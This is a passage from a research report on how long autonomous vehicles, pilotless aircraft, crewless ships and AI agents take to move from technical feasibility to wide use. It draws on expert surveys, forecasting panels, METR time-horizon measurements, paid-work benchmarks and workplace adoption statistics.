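Liability seems to matter less than the fear of a single terrible accident. Waymo owns its cars, so there is little doubt about who pays. The company cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Pricing the risk is harder for outsiders. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), on insurance for cars that move into new areas, had to estimate Waymo's mileage from company announcements. Depending on the estimate, the rate of reported crashes ranged from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles. But Teoh and colleagues note that two accidents ended whole programmes: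 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023.

### Acceptance by passengers and staff

Only 23 percent of the 312 people surveyed in *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* were willing to fly without a pilot. When the question assumed a better safety record than human pilots have, 47 percent said they were likely to fly and another 31 percent highly likely. Because 93 percent of respondents were aged 18 to 34, these percentages mean little for airline passengers in general, but the increase suggests that much of the reluctance comes from a lack of proof that pilotless aircraft are safe.

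Staff know the work better and are harder to persuade. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) reports a survey of 125 current, former and trainee pilots, 101 of whom rejected smaller crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 125 pilots rated one pilot for the whole flight at 1.59 and one pilot during the cruise at 2.12. Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting, with a correlation of 0.32. Worry about losing their jobs had no measurable link to acceptance, but the scale for job worries was the least reliable in the survey. A single questionnaire also can't establish what causes pilots to accept or reject smaller crews.

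Norwegian researchers surveyed 1,009 captains and mates about autonomous ships and let them answer in their own words. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the twelve concerns they found, from power failures to maintenance. One officer asked, "Who will evacuate passengers?" The researcher Asbjørn Lein Aalberg was surprised by how many worried that their own skills would fade as the ship did more of the work. Designers should want to hear these concerns early, but they don't show that officers delay adoption. Norway's roads administration has required new ferries on one fjord crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026, regardless of officers' views.

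Waymo's ridership suggests that what people say about a machine they have never used doesn't reliably predict whether they will use it. Driverless trucks and crewless cargo ships are behind driverless taxis, even though freight has no passengers to reassure.

### Infrastructure

Some systems need equipment that the operator doesn't own. An airliner can land itself in fog only at an approved runway, and a ship without a crew needs a port that can moor it. Driverless taxis have mostly avoided this need. Waymo maps ordinary streets and drives on them, without the dedicated lanes that planners once discussed. Infrastructure may still affect how many cars a city can absorb. Open Plans, which campaigns for less car traffic in New York, expects the shortage of parking there to make robotaxis drive many more empty miles.

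### Why rankings of barriers are weak evidence

Many researchers ask experts which obstacle matters most. In Roland Berger's 2025 survey of just over 20 people in shipping, connected infrastructure got 28 percent and regulation got 26. If respondents could choose several answers, 12 and 11 votes out of 43 would round to those figures, so the two may be only one vote apart.

In *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study Barriers to the Adoption*, Raj, Kumar and Bansal (2019) took ten barriers to adopting autonomous cars from 42 papers and had six experts check the list. Eighteen experts then judged how far reducing each barrier would reduce each of the others. Raj and colleagues used these judgements to calculate a ranking and sort the barriers into causes and effects. Lack of customer acceptance ranked first, and they advised tackling it through industry standards and regulation.

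The causal claims here are the beliefs of eighteen experts; nobody measured what happened after a barrier was removed. The sensitivity test gave some experts more weight than others, which shows whether the ranking depends on particular experts but not whether they were right. So far the evidence does not support the cause they ranked first, since ridership grew quickly in the cities where Waymo could open.

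Rankings of obstacles would have the same main weakness even with larger panels. If a service needs a permit, a working system and an affordable car, removing the top-ranked obstacle changes nothing until the other two are gone. Texas removed the legal obstacle and waited five years for a service. Respondents also tend to name the obstacle they meet in their own work, so Raj's experts named customers, respondents at the marine equipment fair named infrastructure, and the Japanese panel named law. Comparing places that differ in one obstacle, or one place before and after a rule changes, gives better evidence, but such cases are scarce.

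### Whether the system ever worked

A sceptic could argue that a system that needs a fixed area, good weather and people on call was never feasible, and that the "deployment lag" is time spent finishing the engineering.

In each case, if use spreads after a law, a price or a customer changes while the system stays the same, the system already worked, but if use has to wait for a better version, the sceptic is right that it did not.

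Paid rides in San Francisco pass the test, because the same cars were already carrying people for free. The Trident and the VC10 are also evidence against the sceptic's view, at least partly, because fog on their routes strongly affected how often each used automatic landing. But the VC10's equipment was also unreliable, which was an engineering fault.

Several other cases support the sceptic's view, including Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones, mooring on Yara's ship, and the lone airline pilot who falls ill. In each case, the machine could do the most visible part of the job but not what the crew does when something goes wrong.

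The objection applies to many prototypes but not to lag in general. It also explains some of the scatter in the forecasts, because panels can date feasibility from different points. A panel that starts from the first good demonstration will find a long lag, much of it the time engineers need to finish the system. If the panel starts from the first system that handles its own failures, the lag is shorter and comes mostly from permits, prices and the replacement of old fleets.

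## Surveys asking AI experts about capability and adoption

Many of the panels that forecast when driverless cars and crewless ships would arrive did not make clear whether a date meant a working system or one in ordinary use. The largest surveys of AI researchers ask only when a working system will be possible, with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also asked a panel of AI experts how much people will use AI.

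### The researcher surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, has led four rounds of one survey. The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) answered. The second round, in 2022, had 738 respondents. The third, held in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to about 18,500 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) answered. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that results from the fourth round, held in 2024, were "coming soon".

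The 15 percent response rate could have biased the results. Grace's team tried to limit this by offering respondents $50 and not mentioning AI risk in the invitation. They found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and expected advanced AI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

The survey defines "feasible" generously for individual tasks. A task counts if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. For AI as a whole, there are two questions:

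- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI):** when will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- **Full automation of labour (FAOL):** when will it be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they think an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The researchers fit a curve to each person's points and average the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 10 or 50 percent.

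| | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the two | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

### Why the gap is not a deployment lag

Both questions are about feasibility, so the 69 years between the 2047 date for tasks and the later date for occupations do not measure how long adoption will take. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The two dates should be nearly the same.

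The researchers also gave the two questions to different people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated a date for HLMI and 774 estimated one for FAOL, so the 69-year gap is between two groups' answers and is not any one expert's estimate of the lag. In the Japanese surveys, the same expert gave both dates.

The gap between the two forecasts also doesn't change the way an estimate of adoption lag would. It shrank by 35 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though nothing happened in those fourteen months that would make companies reorganise decades faster.

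Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question had first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and then named a job that would be among the last to go, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite being told to consider only feasibility. If so, part of the gap reflects an expected lag between feasibility and adoption, but nobody can tell how much.

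The 2016 answers contradict each other even more plainly. Respondents asked about tasks expected machines to surpass humans at all of them, including AI research, in 45 years, while those asked about occupations expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

Smaller changes in wording also changed the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name the year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 weights the two answers equally, so a different weighting would change it.

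An earlier survey may explain why a question about "all occupations" draws such late dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid for, and expected it to do 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. By these estimates, going from 90 to 99 percent would take as long as going from 21.5 to 90. Someone who has just been asked to name the last job to be automated is probably thinking about those last few percent.

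### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Roughly once a month, it surveys them and puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The first full report is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

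Some questions are about capability, such as test scores or the length of task a model can finish. Others are about use, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Question | Kind | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on a test of hard programming problems | Capability | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
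| Longest software task a model completes 80% of the time | Capability | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| The same, at 8 hours | Capability | 2030 | Open |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Capability, on the market | 2050 | Open |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Use | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 5.7% in August 2025 |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | Use | About 20% in 2030 | About 1% |

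Almost immediately after experts forecast AI's programming performance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score they had expected at the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that it scored 33 percent on one quarterly set of problems. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower.

The forecasts of task length use a measure from the evaluation group METR, which rates a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half 80 percent of the time. Before it closed, METR had measured an Anthropic model at just over three hours, close to what the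 experts expected for the end of the year.

The experts' two answers about task length are also hard to reconcile. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2028. Respondents seem to have extended the trend for a few months and then assumed it would slow sharply.

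The panel forecast when a majority of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is stricter than feasibility because the system must be on sale, but it doesn't require anyone to use it. The 2050 date assumes that the majority agrees before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s.

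One of the panel's early questions asked experts what share of panelists would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The average answer was 23 percent for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario happening by 2030. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this share is not a probability. An expert who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would pick "rapid" would see almost no chance of a majority picking it. FRI later corrected its description.

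### What the Japanese surveys expected of AI

Japan's national surveys have included AI since the 1980s, but not steadily. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) searched every round for topics that mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
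| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The two peaks follow the AI booms of the 1980s and the 2010s. A survey covers only the topics its committees choose, and the 2010 committees included none that mentioned AI by name, twelve years before ChatGPT. A search for two terms misses related topics such as machine translation. Some ideas returned in later surveys. For example, the 1987 and 1992 surveys included a workstation that does a secretary's work, and the 2019 survey included an AI system that schedules meetings, prepares documents and drafts reports.

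In the 2019 round, NISTEP's experts expected technology that generates text, images and sound that don't strike people as odd to be feasible in 2027 and in use in Japan in 2029. They expected natural-feeling conversation with a machine to be feasible in 2028 and in use there in 2030. ChatGPT was available in Japan from its release in November 2022, and image generators such as Midjourney had opened to the public a few months earlier. Sound took a little longer. The feasibility dates were about four or five years too late, much like those for driverless taxis.

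The forecast adoption dates were even less accurate, at about six or seven years too late, because the panel had also expected a two-year lag after feasibility and there was hardly any. For the eleven topics on data science and AI, the forecast lag was one to three years, and exactly two for seven of them. For every autonomous vehicle in the same survey, it was four years. The experts were right that software would reach users faster than vehicles, but they did not foresee a product that a laboratory could release worldwide as soon as it was ready.

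The AI secretary forecast is harder to score because the topic requires AI to "replace" secretarial work. The experts gave 2027 and 2030. Current AI agents can do most of the listed work, from arranging meetings to writing proposals, but whether they replace secretarial work depends on how offices use them.

### Capability forecasts that have come due

The researcher surveys and FRI's panels have produced many forecasts of what AI would be able to do and when. The table includes some that were too early, some that were too late, and one, for truck driving, that is still unresolved.

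| Milestone | Asked in | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Chatbots, by about 2023 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots, by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet |
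| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents, in 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

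The largest errors are in mathematics. OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result 24 years later than this. Their question required the system to work without further human input, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up a method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if he is right, the forecast's error changes little, because AI has solved so much else. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

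AI's progress in Olympiad mathematics also surprised forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with the best general forecasting records, predicted events related to global risks. According to the first accuracy results, which FRI announced in September 2025, the experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were far off, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts, who knew the field.

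A table like this one makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were. In 2026, a forecast for 2045 can be shown to be too late if the milestone has already been reached, but it can't yet be shown to be too early. A fairer test would use only forecasts whose dates have passed. The 2016 respondents expected 20 of their 32 milestones within ten years, and checking those 20 would show whether their forecasts tended to be too early or too late. The AI forecasting specialists in a Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked this kind of checking among the highest research priorities.

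The selection cannot explain everything, though. In 2023 the surveyed researchers placed six of 39 tasks more than ten years away, according to the journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Three years later AI had done at least two of the six, the two with the latest predicted dates. The journal version also compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 round. For 15 of them, researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, shortly before AI gained many of those abilities.

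Forecasts for the near future have been more accurate. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecaster was about right on benchmark scores, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These forecasters were self-selected and, as a group, expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the academic researchers did. Their accuracy does not prove the early date right, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 no better than those who expected it later.

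The forecasting method can matter more than which experts are asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard most past forecasts of AI as poor, but single out one that worked. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the world champion in 1997. They had thirty years of data on a single measure, and the lack of any such measure for "every task" is one reason the HLMI dates move so much.

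The forecast for folding laundry, a physical task, is the only one in the table that has proved too early. The forecast for truck driving, which is also physical, is not due until 2027. Researchers in 2016 expected robots to fold clothes four years before software could write a school essay. They seem to have judged difficulty by how hard a task is for a person, as did the Michigan panel, which expected private cars to drive themselves on freeways before taxis drove themselves in cities.

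### Whether adoption forecasts erred the same way

Forecasts of how much people would use AI software have also been too low. The median expert on FRI's panel predicted that people would use generative AI in 4 percent of US work hours in 2025. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the share was already about 4.1 percent in November 2024 and reached 5.7 percent by August 2025.

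Their forecast for 2030 also implies a slowdown. Getting from 5.7 to 18 percent by mid-2030 would take growth of about 27 percent a year, roughly half the rate between those two measurements. Growth usually slows as a technology spreads, so 18 percent is not unreasonable. The forecast in a small play-money market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, is a little higher, with even odds at 20 to 25 percent.

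Revenue is another sign of adoption because it reflects what customers will pay for. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, people who were about right on benchmarks underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

By contrast, the forecast that driverless cars will make a fifth of American ride-hailing trips by mid-2030 looks too high at present, as most adoption forecasts for driverless cars have been. Driverless cars made about 0.27 percent of these trips at the end of 2024, when Waymo was giving around 150,000 rides a week. Waymo's half a million rides a week in late 2026 would be about 0.9 percent if the total number of trips has stayed the same. To reach a fifth by mid-2030, driverless services would have to more than double their rides every year, but Waymo's rides took about nineteen months to double. The forecast could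 still come true if Tesla or another company expands quickly.

Software spreads faster when people already own the equipment it runs on, as chatbots did compared with the early internet. An expert who applies one typical lag between feasibility and adoption to both software and self-driving cars will predict adoption too late for the software and too early for the cars.

This evidence is thin because only a handful of AI adoption forecasts have reached their target dates, and most of those concern chatbots and similar tools. The work-hours question measures time in which a person uses generative AI, so it includes time a worker spends getting help with an email but may leave out time an agent spends working on its own. Even if the panel's forecast of 18 percent proved exactly right, it would not show how much work people had handed over to agents.

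## How much AI agents are actually used

By late 2026, the best AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, while about one in six US employees used AI of any kind at work every day. These figures cover different work, so they don't measure how far use lags behind capability. Measuring that lag requires data on both for the same tasks, which only a few studies have.

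### The length of task agents can complete

Forecasters most often measure agents by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the successful times for each task. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

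The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long people take to do it, not by how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, and a computer can check most of the answers. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's day of work.

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's staff expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks hard enough for the model.

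METR published results with longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had projected that AI would finish tasks of a month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Two more doublings from 40 hours would reach about that length around mid-2027.

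The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

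A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

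### Tests on paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. The projects had a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Three people compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

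| Agent | Share of projects passed |
| --- | --- |
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in under eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

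Time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to how well agents do other kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4 percent of the projects here, although its time horizon of about 12 hours roughly matches the length of the median project, which might suggest a pass rate near half. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, so the curve METR fits to software tasks does not fit this work. Agents can finish some long coding jobs in minutes but still fail at transcribing music.

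The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average project price of $633, and the client would still have to find the one in six that was good enough. Software cannot yet do that checking reliably. An automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did.

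The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 percent on average, including credit for partly finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

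Even a perfect score on such tests would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas much of a job is working out what the task is.

### What surveys count as use

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. About a quarter now say yes, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, as the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows.

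Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the question changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for accounting or marketing. Federal Reserve (2026) figures imply that about 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording. By the end of the year, under the new wording, the figure was about 18 percent. Much of the increase probably came from the change in wording.

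The share of firms using AI gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18 percent of firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers.

In an August 2026 Gallup poll, 16 percent of employees said they used AI in their role every day, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the figures were 10, 23 and 45 percent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share using AI daily grew by about 60 percent, while the share using it at all grew by less than a fifth. Most of the recent change came from people using it more often.

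Other surveys use different thresholds for what counts as AI use. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41 percent of people in a national survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Latest share |
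| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | US firms | Any AI, in any function, in the last two weeks | About 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | Any AI in their role, every day | 16% |
| Gallup | US employees | Any AI in their role, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Survey cited by Allen | US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| McKinsey | Companies | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

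None of these figures separates agents from chatbots, so an engineer who runs ten agents every day counts the same as someone who asks a chatbot one question a day. Gallup has asked which tools people use, but its list, as reproduced by the blog mr-branding (2025), had no entry for agents. Among employees who used AI, 61 percent used chatbots or virtual assistants and 14 percent used coding assistants, the category closest to agents. That 14 percent is about 6 percent of all employees.

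In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10 percent reported expanding use in any single function, such as finance or sales. These are managers' accounts of their organisations, so they don't show how much work the agents did.

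Firms can predict their own AI adoption a few months ahead. According to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, slightly more than 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 percent.

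### Capability and use on one scale

*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares what AI could do in each occupation with what people use it for. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do at least twice as fast, according to ratings from 2023. Its observed exposure counts only those tasks that people did with Claude at work, according to Anthropic's records. Tasks that people handed over completely got full weight, and tasks where Claude only helped got half. For computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent.

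The 61-point gap is probably larger than the real lag in adoption, for at least two reasons. The records cover only Claude, so a task that people do with ChatGPT can look as if no one uses AI for it. The ratings are also judgements about whether AI could speed up a task, not tests of whether it does the task well. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which the raters considered fully exposed, although the records contain no use of Claude for it.

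Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping or being interrupted by its user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, but a typical one lasted about 45 seconds. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours of human work, which an agent might finish in one or two hours, so the longest stretches were fairly close to the limit of the technology and typical ones were far below it. Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom, letting it act without step-by-step approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users.

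*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests that the limit on the length of tasks agents can complete is itself lower than METR's figures imply. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published on work their own employees gave to agents. Faisal reports that the task horizon at 80 percent reliability was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for the same models gives horizons of roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

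These multiples are uncertain because Naam estimated the longer horizons from a different index of model ability, and because employees may give agents problems that nobody could solve in the time available. But their direction is consistent with METR's finding that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. If even a tenth of the difference is real, some of what looks like slow adoption is users correctly judging that the agent would fail.

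Researchers outside the AI companies have so far measured either what AI can do or how much it is used, and none has yet matched the two kinds of data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, and rarely jumps from useless to capable in one area. The Census working paper by Bonney and colleagues tracks AI use by firms, in business functions and in workers' tasks.

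### Software compared with health care, law and government

The companies that build AI are also its heaviest users. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday in its research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Some of OpenAI's staff ran many agents at once, but most used them sparingly.

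AI use is much lower outside the software industry. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, but only a quarter of all firms do. In Gallup's August 2025 survey, 76 percent of technology employees used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 58 percent in finance and 37 percent in health care (HR Grapevine, 2025). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places farming, transport and construction firms near the bottom nationally for AI use.

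Use varies much more between fields for agents than for AI in general. In Anthropic's autonomy study, software engineering accounted for about half of the actions agents took through the company's public API, while health care and law accounted for about 1 percent each.

Sector averages can hide heavy use by one profession. The American Medical Association found that 66 percent of physicians used AI in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier, although many other health workers have little reason to use it. Thomson Reuters found that 26 percent of legal organisations used generative AI in 2025, up from 14 percent. Data on government are poorer because the Census survey covers only businesses. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the list does not show how many officials use them.

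Availability does not explain these differences. Seed companies had to breed hybrid corn for each region, but a hospital can buy the same model as a software company on the same day. Software has other advantages:

- Agents are better at it, partly because developers can train them on problems whose answers a program can check.
- Tests catch many errors before customers see them, and a programmer can undo a bad change.
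- The people who use the agents can connect them to their own systems.
- No law reserves programming for licensed professionals.

A doctor or lawyer has to check an agent's work and answer for its mistakes, so even a capable agent saves them no time if checking a draft takes as long as writing one. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

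These advantages occur together, so comparing sectors cannot show how much each one matters. AI laboratories help to separate them because they have the newest models, skilled staff and no regulator to ask before an agent edits their code. Problems with reliability and judgement are mostly what still keep their employees from handing over longer tasks, and other sectors face the same problems. Law, liability, old computer systems and habit could explain at most the additional gap in use between a laboratory and a hospital. Part of that gap exists because agents are worse at clinical work than at code.

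### Effects on output and jobs

Experiments give mixed results on whether AI speeds people up. In early 2025 METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with newer models, in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task and had no group without AI, so it doesn't reverse the earlier result.

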